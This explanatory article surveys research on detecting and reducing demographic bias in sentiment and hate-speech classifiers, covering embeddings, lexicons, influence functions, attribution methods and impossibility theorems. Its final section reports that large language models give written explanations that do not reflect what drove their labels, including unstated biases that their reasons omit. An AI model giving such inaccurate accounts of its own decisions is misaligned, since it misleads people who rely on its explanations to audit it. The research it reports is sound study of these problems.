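Five of the six scores are the same in both sentences and cancel out in the difference, so the whole gap of 1.65 comes from the one word that changes. Therefore s(Italian) − s(Mexican) = 6 × (2.043 − 0.388) = 9.93, which is about the same as the gap between "world-famous" (6.91) and "imaginary" (−2.99).

The score of "Mexican" still depends on the word's embedding and the weights that the classifier learned from the lexicon. To test the embeddings, Speer replaced them and kept the lexicon and the learning method the same. She measured bias with the scores of 153 first names from four groups: White, Black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim. Her measure, the F-value, compares the variation between the groups with the variation within them, and would be around 1 if the groups made no difference.

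| Embeddings | Learned from | F-value | Accuracy on unseen lexicon words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Web pages | 13.0 | 95.0% |
| word2vec | Google News | 15.6 | 94.3% |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | Several sources, with a step to reduce bias | 3.8 | 97.5% |

The choice of embeddings changed the F-value by a factor of four, so they must be a major source of the bias. Embeddings trained on news text were no less biased than those trained on web text. Numberbatch, the least biased, also gave the highest accuracy, which Speer takes as evidence that reducing bias need not reduce accuracy. However, Numberbatch differs from the other two in more than the bias-reducing step, so its accuracy may have other causes. Speer also works on ConceptNet, whose developers use the same lists of names to check their embeddings for bias, so these names are not an entirely independent test. Even with Numberbatch,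 the differences between groups were larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.012).

Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings* (2019), turned this kind of classifier into a measuring instrument. They train it on the same lexicon and let it estimate the probability f(k) that each identity term k is a negative word. They then divide each probability by the sum over all t terms, which gives shares p₁ to pₜ, and calculate how far these are from equal shares:

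relative negative sentiment bias = Σ pᵢ × ln(t × pᵢ)

Suppose three nationalities have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. Their shares are 0.125, 0.125 and 0.75, and the bias is 0.36. The measure only compares the terms with each other, so the bias would be zero if all three had a probability of 0.9. The bias would still be 0.36 for probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.06, although all three terms would be clearly positive.

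For terms of national origin, Sweeney and Najafian measured 0.62 with GloVe, 0.19 with word2vec and 0.01 with ConceptNet's embeddings. For religions, the values were 0.37, 0.10 and 0.03. ConceptNet again did best, but GloVe did worse than word2vec, whereas it did slightly better in Speer's test. The ranking of two sets of embeddings can therefore depend on whether one tests names or nationalities.

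Sweeney and Najafian assume that the lexicon itself is unbiased. They keep it fixed, which shows that the embeddings matter, but only a test with different lexicons could show how much the lexicon contributes. The lexicon's makers had to make arbitrary choices, such as listing "ambitious" as positive and "audacious" as negative. Speer points out that a system that only counts listed words is as biased as whoever made the list. The age bias that Díaz and colleagues found came mainly from word lists.

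### Pretraining and labelled examples can each be enough

Developers build most current classifiers by taking a pretrained language model and training it further on labelled examples. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested how much pretraining and further training each contribute to the final bias. They used the pretrained model RoBERTa to detect toxicity in the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues had used, and to predict people's occupations from online biographies.

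The researchers first changed the pretrained model by adding random noise to its word representations, replacing all its weights with random numbers or, for the biographies, applying a method that removes gender associations. They then trained each version on the labelled examples as usual. The bias of the finished classifiers stayed much the same. For example, the classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she", however strongly the researchers had applied the gender-removal method.

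A regression also suggested that the bias comes from the labelled examples. For toxicity, the false positive rate was 6.3% higher when toxic comments were 10% more prevalent among those mentioning a group. It was only 3.7% higher when the pretrained model's negative associations with the group were one standard deviation stronger.

Removing the labelled examples that mentioned the groups didn't remove most of the bias from a pretrained model. When Steed and colleagues deleted every comment with an identity term from the training data, the model's pattern of bias across terms hardly changed (its correlation with the original pattern was 0.93). The classifier could even rate the single word "gay" as toxic. Without pretraining, the correlation dropped to 0.09, but a few comments with the term were enough to give that model the same biases as the pretrained one.

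Either stage can therefore produce the bias without the other, which explains why removing one of them reduces it so little. It also means that the bias cannot be split into a fixed percentage for each stage. The model without pretraining was a poor classifier, with 67.4% accuracy on the comments compared with 94.3% for the pretrained model, so it may have shown less bias partly because it had learned less.

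Adding texts worked for Dixon and colleagues, while removing texts did not work here, because only added texts contradict the pretrained association. Deleting every comment with "gay" leaves the association unchanged. When harmless texts with the word are added, the classifier scores them too high at first, and training lowers those scores. This explanation is an inference from two different models, and neither team compared the two remedies directly. Kennedy and colleagues reduced the false positives of a pretrained hate-speech classifier by deleting the terms, but they also deleted them from the test texts, so the association could not affect the scores.

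In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) repeated much of this work with BERT and found the same pattern. They also explain that removing "he" and "she" from the biographies fails because other words carry the same information. After they removed 75 words whose representations were close to those of the pronouns, the differences between men and women shrank in every occupation.

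Results on toxicity and occupations may not carry over to sentiment. In the closest comparison for sentiment, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that their pretrained models were less biased than their word-count models. Their Amazon reviews contained equal numbers of each star rating, but an identity term could still be more common at some ratings than others. The two kinds of model also had different designs, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference in bias.

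Pretraining on many languages seems to do more harm. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez, 2023) compared sentiment systems for five languages. Systems that drew on data from other languages were usually more biased than those built for one language, and racial bias was much more common than gender bias. A developer who lacks labelled reviews in one language and borrows them from another may introduce associations that the local data would not have produced.

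### What counting words can show

To check labelled examples for imbalances, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a test that takes into account both how strong an association is and how often the word occurs:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those cases with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word made no difference. For "gay" in the Wikipedia comments, p̂ is about 0.58, p₀ is 0.096 and n is about 640, so z is about 41. For "Muslim", z is 3.7. For "black", it is only 1.5, a difference that could easily be chance. Because Gardner and colleagues test tens of thousands of words at once, they require a much higher z than the usual 2.

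Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove an association between a word and a label. Suppose "gay" is equally common in positive and negative texts, but the people collecting the data reject each positive text containing it with probability r and draw another text instead. The share of collected texts with "gay" that are negative is then 1/(2 − r), or 67% when r is 0.5. The z-statistic for the difference from 50% rises from 1.8 with 30 such texts to 18 with 3,000, but the share stays at 67%.

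If 67% of the texts with "gay" have a negative label, the count also doesn't show whether the writers were hostile or the annotators read hostility into neutral sentences. One way to find out is to give each version of a counterfactual pair to different annotators and see whether the labels differ.

Using more annotators reduces only the errors that differ from one annotator to another. Suppose all annotators rate texts about gay people 0.05 too negatively, and each also has a personal error, typically 0.10 in either direction. Averaging over 100 annotators shrinks the personal error to about 0.01 but leaves the shared error at 0.05. Gardner and colleagues expect social prejudice and instructions given to every annotator to cause such shared errors. Prejudice can also affect the test set's labels, and Steed and colleagues acknowledge that it could have distorted their own measurements of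 bias.

Gardner and colleagues go further and argue that in tasks that require understanding language, every association between a single word and a label is spurious. Even "amazing" shouldn't count by itself as evidence of a positive review, since it can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They accept that the word is useful to a developer who only wants accurate ratings of film reviews. But they object that a classifier relying on it has learned how often reviewers use certain words rather than how sentences express sentiment.

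This argument puts "amazing" and "gay" in the same category, so it is little help to someone looking for bias. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that the causes of an association matter. Suppose "amazing" and "pizza" are both associated with positive reviews, but "pizza" only because the reviewers like pizza. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" changes it. The association with "pizza" depends on who wrote the reviews, and may disappear or reverse among other reviewers.

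Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show that counts can mislead in both directions. A word such as "pizza" may be associated with a label that doesn't depend on it, and a label may depend on a word that has no association with it. For example, if half of all positive and half of all negative reviews contain "isn't", the word predicts nothing by itself, yet deleting it from a sentence reverses the meaning. Someone therefore has to use knowledge of the task to decide which words should not matter. This is usually easy for identity terms in sentiment analysis, but *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that for many words, the correct label depends on the word in some texts and not in others, as with "gay" in online comments.

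Gardner and colleagues also tested whether models learn associations between single words and labels, using models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They gave the models single words as input and compared the 50 words most strongly associated with a label with the 50 least associated. On the larger of two datasets, the most associated words raised the label's probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the least associated words did, depending on the label. On the smaller dataset, the difference was 2 points.

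### Tracing a prediction back to training texts

Another approach starts from a biased prediction and looks for the training examples behind it. The direct method would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes, but nobody can afford to do this for every example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the change without retraining. The influence of training example i on a prediction is

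influence(i) = ∇L(prediction) · H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

L is the model's error, and ∇L is the direction of weight change that increases that error fastest. H describes how sharply the total training error curves around the current weights, and so how far one example can move them. The influence is positive if learning from example i made the model more confident in the prediction.

The formula is exact only for simple models that have finished training. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov therefore tested it on a BERT sentiment classifier trained on 10,000 examples from film reviews (*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, 2020). For each of 50 test sentences, they removed a tenth of the training examples and retrained the model. Removing the examples with the highest influence lowered the model's confidence in its prediction by an average of 6.0 percentage points,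 compared with 1.7 for random examples.

The estimates clearly contain information, but the effect is modest for a thousand examples. Most predictions seem to depend on a great many examples that each matter a little, so a biased score will seldom come from a single example. The method is also slow. Ranking the 10,000 examples for one test sentence took about ten minutes on one graphics processor, so 400 sentences would take almost three days.

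Given a list of influential texts, the reader still has to guess what they have in common. Han and colleagues warn that finding a pattern in the texts is necessary, but not sufficient, to conclude that the model uses it. For example, if most of the influential reviews behind a low score contain "gay", they may also share a topic or an angry tone that the model could be using instead.

In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) narrow the search to the words that make a training text influential. For many predictions, they find the most influential training texts, collect the words responsible for that influence, and rank these words by frequency. Finally, they change the suspect words in test texts and check whether the predictions change.

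One experiment compared the methods on film reviews that contain a numerical rating such as "8/10". A sentiment classifier had learned to use these numbers, and replacing them with the opposite rating changed 34% of its predictions. For each of 100 such reviews, the experiment checked whether a number was among the five words that a method ranked highest. Influential examples alone never revealed a number. Integrated gradients did so for 78% of the reviews, and the combined methods for 48% to 99%, depending on the variant. However, someone who doesn't know the answer in advance can't tell which variant will be best.

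In a hate-speech classifier trained on tweets, the combined method pointed to "white", "trash", "you" and several punctuation marks. Masking "white" changed 33.3% of the predictions for tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8% for a random word. Pezeshkpour and colleagues count "white" as an irrelevant word that the classifier relies on. But some of those tweets probably contain the insult "white trash", where masking "white" should change the prediction.

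They also ran a small test in which nine graduate students looked for associations planted in a sentiment classifier, such as first names that occurred only in positive reviews. The students found 3.7% of the associations using influential examples and 31.6% using integrated gradients. Even with the combined method, they found only 47.0%.

Recent work extends this kind of tracing to large language models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a way to find the training data behind harmful outputs, including stereotypes. It compares gradients of the model's internal representations, because methods that use all the weights are hard to apply to models of this size. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) proposes training one copy of a model slightly towards an output and another slightly away from it, then checking which training texts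 the two copies handle most differently. The method's estimates agreed well with results from retraining models from scratch.

Methods for tracing a model's behavior to its training data can give conflicting results, as explanation methods do. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares several families of these methods and warns that any one may give an incomplete view of which data mattered. A company accused of training on prejudiced text could therefore pick a method that attributes the bias to something else.

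## How reliably do explanations pick out biased predictions and fairer models?

Developers could use explanations to flag individual predictions that depend too much on an identity term, to choose the least biased of several classifiers, or to reduce bias during training. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested all three uses on hate-speech detection. Explanations helped flag biased predictions and reduce bias during training, but they were unreliable for choosing between models.

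The researchers used two collections of online comments, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, and studied race (Black and White), gender (female and male) and religion (Christian, Muslim and Jewish). They left out comments with slurs, since a slur is a good reason to call a comment toxic. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on the comments and prompted three language models (Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) to judge whether a comment was toxic. They explained the predictions with 16 variants of 11 methods, including occlusion, integrated gradients and SHAP.

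They calculated two numbers for each comment x:

sensitive token reliance = the attribution with the largest absolute value among the identity terms in x

individual unfairness = | f(x) − average of f(x′) over the other groups |

Here f is the probability of the label that the classifier gave the original comment, and x′ is the comment with its identity terms replaced by those of another group. Suppose a comment contains "Muslim", with an attribution of −0.02, and "mosque", with an attribution of 0.07. Its reliance is 0.07. If the classifier gives the comment an 80% probability of being harmless, but gives the Christian version 90% and the Jewish version 86%, the unfairness is |0.80 − 0.88|, or 0.08.

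Individual unfairness is the absolute value of a counterfactual gap. The study therefore measured how well explanations predict the result of a word-swap test, which counts a difference in scores as unfair even when the two comments deserve different scores. The formula can also miss gaps for religion, because it averages the other groups' scores before taking the absolute value. If a comment scored 0.80 and its Christian and Jewish versions scored 0.70 and 0.90, the unfairness would be zero, although each gap is 0.10.

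### Flagging predictions within one model

For each explanation method, Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between reliance and unfairness over one classifier's predictions. They did this separately for each group and predicted label, and averaged the absolute values. These are some of the results for race in Civil Comments:

| Explanation method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring the sign | 0.66 | 0.26 |
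| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

A word's gradient is a list of numbers, and the L2 norm and the mean are two ways of turning it into one attribution. If the list is (0.3, −0.4, 0.1), the mean is zero because the numbers cancel. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, is 0.51. The norm shows that the word matters, but not whether it raises or lowers the score.

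A correlation of 0.32 is weak but can still be useful for sorting predictions. When the researchers split 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions into halves by gradient norm, unfairness averaged 5.02 percentage points in the upper half and 0.09 in the lower. Someone who checked only the upper half would find 98% of the total unfairness.

Part of this success may have little to do with identity terms. When a classifier gives a label a probability close to 1, changing any single word has little effect on that probability, so both the gradient and the counterfactual gap are close to zero. Sorting by gradient norm would then mostly separate uncertain predictions from confident ones. Wang and colleagues also tried normalising the attributions, which should partly correct for this, but the raw values worked better. Comparing these results with those for control words in the same comments would show how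 much of the correlation is specific to identity terms.

Predicting the result of a word swap from an explanation, instead of doing the swap, doesn't require a matching term for every other group, so it also works on texts in which a swap would produce nonsense. A swap takes one more run of the classifier for each replacement, while occlusion took 4.2 seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B and a gradient took 0.24 seconds. Both approaches need a list of identity terms, but the list can be short. Calculating reliance from just five pronouns, instead of 222 words for each gender, hardly changed the correlations.

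An experiment that didn't judge explanations by word swaps also supports the L2 norm. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial words in two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments. In the simplest version, one planted word always meant a positive label and another a negative one. Classifiers trained on the altered texts got almost every planted example right, while classifiers trained on the original texts got half right, no better than guessing. The planted words must therefore have determined the predictions, so a good explanation should rank them first.

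For BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient ranked the planted word first in 99% of the texts, while the mean of the gradient did so in only 39% to 44%. Integrated gradients ranged from 16% to 99%, depending on the collection and on settings such as the baseline. For an LSTM, an older kind of network, the gradient norm found the planted word in only 29% to 37% of the Wikipedia comments. Multiplying the gradient by the input found it in all of them, although this method had done badly for BERT.

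A planted word that decides the label is easier to find than an identity term that shifts a score by a few points. Still, the two studies agree on BERT, and Bastings and colleagues show that a method that works on one kind of network may not work on another.

Wang and colleagues also ran a small sentiment test on 1,000 tweets that mention men or women. Occlusion and the L2 variants again did well for two language models. The paper describes this as a test of gender bias in the text but of racial bias in the chart caption. This is the most direct evidence that the result carries over to sentiment analysis, though one small collection isn't enough to establish that.

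### Choosing between models

To test model selection, Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of each trained classifier and four prompts for each language model. In each set, one was ordinary and the others were meant to be less biased. They ranked the versions by average absolute reliance on a validation set of 200 or 500 comments and checked whether this matched their order by average unfairness on separate test comments. As a baseline, they ranked the versions by unfairness on the validation set, which means measuring counterfactual gaps directly.

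No explanation method matched the baseline consistently, although a few did well for particular models and kinds of bias. For the language models, the baseline reproduced the correct order. It has an advantage because it measures the quantity that defines that order, but anyone who can run a classifier on edited comments can measure it too. Neither the explanations nor the baseline predicted differences in error rates between groups better than chance.

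Explanations can work within a model and fail between models because a correlation ignores scale. Here are invented numbers for two models and three comments:

| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, reliance | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Model A, unfairness | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Model B, reliance | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Model B, unfairness | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

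Within each model, reliance predicts unfairness perfectly. But Model B has half the average reliance of Model A and twice the unfairness, so a developer who chose the model with lower reliance would pick the less fair one.

The scale can differ because an attribution doesn't depend on how the classifier treats the other group. If "Black" and "White" both raise the toxicity score by 0.10, the attribution of "Black" is 0.10 and the gap between the two words is zero. If "Black" raises the score by 0.03 and "White" lowers it by 0.03, the attribution of "Black" is only 0.03 but the gap is 0.06. Training against bias can make a classifier treat the two words alike while both still affect the score. Wang and colleagues suspect that debiasing changes the attributions in ways that make models hard to compare.

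In work on medical images, *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) points out that a model can use features differently for two groups and still produce similar outputs, because positive and negative differences cancel when the model adds up the contributions. A small gap in outputs therefore doesn't imply a small gap in attributions.

Attributions can also change when a developer retrains the same model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied features so strongly correlated that equally good models can rely on either one. They proved that no ranking of such features can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Averaging the attributions from at least 25 retrained models made the rankings stable, but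 interchangeable features then tie.

"Muslim" and "mosque" often occur together in text, so one training run may produce a classifier that relies mainly on "Muslim" and another run may produce one that relies mainly on "mosque". A lower attribution for "Muslim" in the second classifier would be correct, but it wouldn't be evidence that the classifier treats texts about Muslims better. Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP audits for hidden discrimination are unreliable when features are correlated. Word swaps on a single trained classifier avoid this problem, though their results may not hold for a retrained copy either.

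### Using explanations to reduce bias

The less biased versions in the selection test came from established methods that don't use explanations. None of these methods improved every measure. The table shows results for two of the six methods, for BERT and race. Accuracy is in percent and the other columns are in percentage points. The last two columns give the differences between comments about Black and White people in the false positive rate (the share of harmless comments labelled toxic) and the false negative rate (the share of toxic comments missed).

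| Training | Accuracy | Average unfairness | Difference in false positives | Difference in false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.4 | 3.17 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Adding copies with identity terms swapped | 76.8 | 0.50 | 5.9 | 18.5 |
| Balancing groups and labels | 78.0 | 4.43 | 2.4 | 10.6 |

Counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of the training comments with the identity terms swapped, nearly closed the counterfactual gap but almost doubled the difference in missed toxic comments. Both can happen at once because real comments about Black and White people differ in more than the identity term. A classifier can ignore the term and still be worse at recognising the kinds of abuse that are more common in comments about one group.

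Wang and colleagues then trained models with a penalty on the attributions of identity terms, as Kennedy and colleagues and Liu and Avci had done. They tried several explanation methods and chose the penalty's strength using a combination of accuracy and fairness on the validation set. The penalty reduced the difference in false negatives for race, gender and religion, usually with little loss of accuracy. With one version based on integrated gradients, the difference for race fell from 8.9 points to 2.1, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%.

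A single classifier may not show all these gains, because the researchers chose the penalty's strength separately for each measure of fairness. Some measures also got worse. With the same version of the penalty, the difference in false positives rose from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even though the researchers had chosen the strength to keep that difference low.

Combining a penalty with augmentation reduced the average unfairness for race to 0.001 points. But the researchers don't report the accuracy of the combined models, and a classifier that gave every comment the same score would have zero unfairness.

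Training with a penalty on attributions might also make a classifier's bias harder to detect with explanations. To check this, Wang and colleagues repeated the first test on classifiers trained with a penalty. Occlusion and most of the L2 variants still predicted unfairness about as well as before. Attention weights did much worse, especially when the penalty had targeted attention. So even after such training, differences in attribution between comments can show which predictions to check.

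### Faithfulness is a poor guide to choosing a method

Wang and colleagues found no clear relationship between how faithful an explanation method is and how well it detects bias. They measured faithfulness by masking the words with the highest attributions and recording how far the probability of the predicted label fell, and by keeping only those words and recording how well they preserved the prediction.

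On BERT, DecompX, which tracks each word's contribution through the network, was the most faithful method by both measures. Masking the words it ranked highest lowered the probability by 16.1 points on average, but its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40. Masking the top words from occlusion without the sign lowered the probability by only 0.8 points, yet that method had the highest correlation with unfairness, at 0.66.

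Unsigned occlusion gets a low faithfulness score partly because the test masks its top words, and some of those count against the predicted label, so masking them raises the probability instead of lowering it. The faithfulness tests also cover every word in a text, while a search for bias needs correct values only for the identity terms. This result is therefore a reason to distrust these two tests as a guide to detecting bias, but it doesn't show that an explanation can misrepresent what the model uses and still be good evidence.

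### People and language models as judges of bias

In a small study, six annotators looked at explanations for 48 predictions and rated, from 1 to 5, how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The correlation between their ratings and individual unfairness was 0.43 for unsigned occlusion explanations, 0.40 for attention weights and 0.25 for SHAP. The annotators found one of the gradient methods easiest to interpret, but the correlation for that method was only 0.12.

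With so few predictions, a correlation of 0.43 could easily be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 in a larger sample. The study also had no condition without explanations, and annotators read each comment first, so they may have recognised some of the risky cases from the text alone.

People may also find explanations more convincing for some groups than for others. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) compared attributions in hate-speech detection with the words that human annotators had marked as reasons for the label. They matched better for some groups than for others, and reducing bias in the predictions didn't remove this difference. A good match makes an explanation plausible, but the model may still have used other words.

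Asking a language model whether a prediction was biased worked worse than using explanations. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B judge Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions on comments about race. In one version, the judge answered whether stereotypes had influenced the prediction. In the other, it named the five words that had mattered most, and the researchers checked whether an identity term was among them. The predictions a good judge flags should have a higher average unfairness than the rest.

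| Judge | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct question | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct question | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient norm, upper half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

When asked directly, Qwen3-4B flagged predictions as biased that were among the fairest. GPT-OSS-120B did better, but the predictions flagged by the gradient norm were more biased on average, even though there were five times as many. One likely reason is that the judges had to guess how the classifier would react to a different group, while the gradient comes from the classifier's own calculations. A stronger judge would still have to guess, though it might do so more accurately.

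Two studies report problems with using language models to judge whether a text is biased, which is a different task from judging whether a prediction is biased. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports that typos and informal spelling make these models more likely to call neutral text biased. For three of the four models tested, the opposite error, calling biased text neutral, was less common. Social media posts often contain typos, so an automatic count of biased posts may be too high. *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (2026) adds that the models can also apply social stereotypes when judging, for instance in their assumptions about who would accept a biased statement.

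### Biases that nobody suspects

All of these tests started from a list of identity terms. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when users don't know what to look for. They trained image classifiers to rely on an irrelevant signal, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of hands, and compared these classifiers' explanations with those of normal classifiers.

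They also showed 200 people the predictions of a dog-breed classifier, most of them with explanations, and asked whether they would recommend it for use. The concept-based method led participants to clearly reject the faulty classifiers, but only if they had heard about possible irrelevant signals. No other explanation method did so in either group. Students in the text experiment by Pezeshkpour and colleagues also missed more than half of the planted associations.

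The pessimistic result doesn't carry over directly to a search for known identity terms. The tester already suspects "gay" or "Muslim", can see the word in the text, and can average over thousands of predictions instead of judging a few pictures. It does apply to associations that nobody has put on a list, such as the Bengali classifier's preference for one word for water over another. A ranking of the whole vocabulary may contain such a word, but somebody still has to recognise it as a sign of group membership. (The evidence on unknown signals is not all negative: *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanation methods and concludes that some may detect them.)

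Explanation methods can raise false alarms even when the tester knows what to look for. When Adebayo and colleagues added the hospital tag to images given to a normal classifier, several methods highlighted the tag although the classifier didn't use it. A method could likewise give "gay" a large attribution in a classifier that ignores the word, so testers need to confirm a high attribution by swapping the word for another.

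### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said that different methods had often given them conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In a follow-up study, 86% of the responses showed that people either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them.

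They also compared six methods on a classifier of news articles. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the 11 top-ranked words were in the same position in both rankings. This measure is strict, since shifting every word in a ranking down one place would leave no matches with the original. A looser measure counts the words that appear in both top-11 lists, in any order. The plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input shared 61% of their top words, compared with about 25% for random rankings of texts of this length.

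When the identity term is already known, how a method ranks the other words hardly matters. The tester needs only the term's attribution in each text, always from the same method, and can compare it with the attributions of control words. But the choice of method still matters a lot, as the range from 0.06 to 0.66 on BERT shows. Some of the disagreement between methods comes from the preferences for certain words and positions that Kamp and colleagues measured, so agreement between two methods with the same preference would be weak evidence that either is right. A better way to choose a method is to plant a known association in the same kind of classifier and see which method finds it.

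### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular methods can be no better than guessing at showing how a model reacts to a change in its input. The main theorem covers methods that are "complete" and "linear", including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction on a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect.

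Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide whether a model reacts to small changes in a feature. Let sensitivity be the probability of detecting such a reaction that the test can guarantee for every model that has one, and specificity the guaranteed probability of a correct all-clear for every model that doesn't. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A test that guarantees 90% sensitivity can therefore guarantee at most 10% specificity. Flagging 90% of cases at random, without looking at the model, would do equally well.

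An invented example shows how an attribution can mislead. Suppose a sentiment classifier scores a sentence 0.50 when it contains "gay", 0.60 when "straight" takes its place and 0.40 when "tall" does. If the baseline consists of these three versions in equal parts, its average score is also 0.50, so the SHAP value of "gay" is zero when only this word varies. But the counterfactual gap between "gay" and "straight" is 0.50 − 0.60, or −0.10.

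The theorem assumes that the model could be almost any function, which is roughly true of neural networks before training. It describes the worst case, so it doesn't imply that attributions are useless for a particular trained classifier. The proof also assumes numerical features that can change by small amounts, although Bilodeau and colleagues write that it extends to features with enough distinct values. The theorem covers attributions for a single input, not attributions aggregated over many texts. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all of these tests, while simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

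The theorem doesn't cover the methods that worked best for Wang and colleagues. Occlusion is not complete, because its attributions can add up to more than the change in the score. Taking the L2 norm of integrated gradients also removes completeness, since a norm is never negative and the attributions no longer add up to the difference from the baseline. The proof therefore doesn't contradict the correlations on BERT, although being outside the theorem doesn't guarantee that a method works. SHAP, which the theorem does cover, had one of the lowest correlations.

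Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and observing the output directly. This can take a lot of computation for numerical features. In their example, detecting with over 90% reliability whether a model reacts to small changes in ten pixels takes about 20,000 evaluations. An identity term usually has only a few dozen sensible replacements, so a tester can try them all.

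## What changes when a large language model gives both the label and the explanation?

A developer can now get sentiment labels without training a classifier, by sending each text to a large language model, a general program that writes text in response to instructions, and asking whether the text is positive, negative or neutral. The developer can ask for reasons in the same request. Given a message from a deaf hotel guest, the model might answer "negative" and add that the guest complains about slow service.

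A language model's written explanation differs from an attribution, which comes from measuring a word's effect on the score. The model generates the explanation word by word, as it does the label, and no step checks the explanation against whatever produced the label. An explanation written after the label can't have influenced it. One written before the label can, but so can parts of the text that the explanation never mentions.

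A written explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) takes its title from this distinction. Readers can sometimes check an explanation directly. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 rewrote texts to reverse their sentiment and listed what it had changed, such as tone, phrasing or emoji. The lists could be checked against the original and rewritten texts, and they were often imprecise or inconsistent.

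Researchers usually can't see what caused a label, so they test whether a model's explanations agree with its behaviour. If a model names certain words as the reason for its answer, removing them should change the answer. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, ran such checks and found that the results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. Good results on another task are therefore little reason to trust the same model's explanations of sentiment labels.

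### Testing for an unstated bias

A word swap can test an explanation along with the label:

1. Make many counterfactual pairs, and have the model label each text and give its reasons.
2. Count the pairs in which the label changes, separately for each direction.
3. Check whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain.
4. In the pairs whose labels changed, count how often the reasons cite the group.

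If the labels change systematically but the reasons seldom cite the group, the model has an unstated bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for yes-or-no decisions and counts a bias as unstated only if the reasons cite the feature in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changes.

Suppose 1,000 invented pairs differ only in whether a neighbour is Muslim or Christian. The model gives both versions the same label in 940 pairs. In 45 pairs only the Muslim version is negative, and in 15 only the Christian version is. Random instability should produce about 30 of each. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues use, compares the two counts:

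(45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 15

Chance alone would produce a value this high about once in 10,000 tests. The word "Muslim" therefore raises the share of negative labels by 30 in 1,000, or 3 percentage points. If the reasons cite religion in 6 of the 60 changed pairs, or 10%, the bias counts as unstated.

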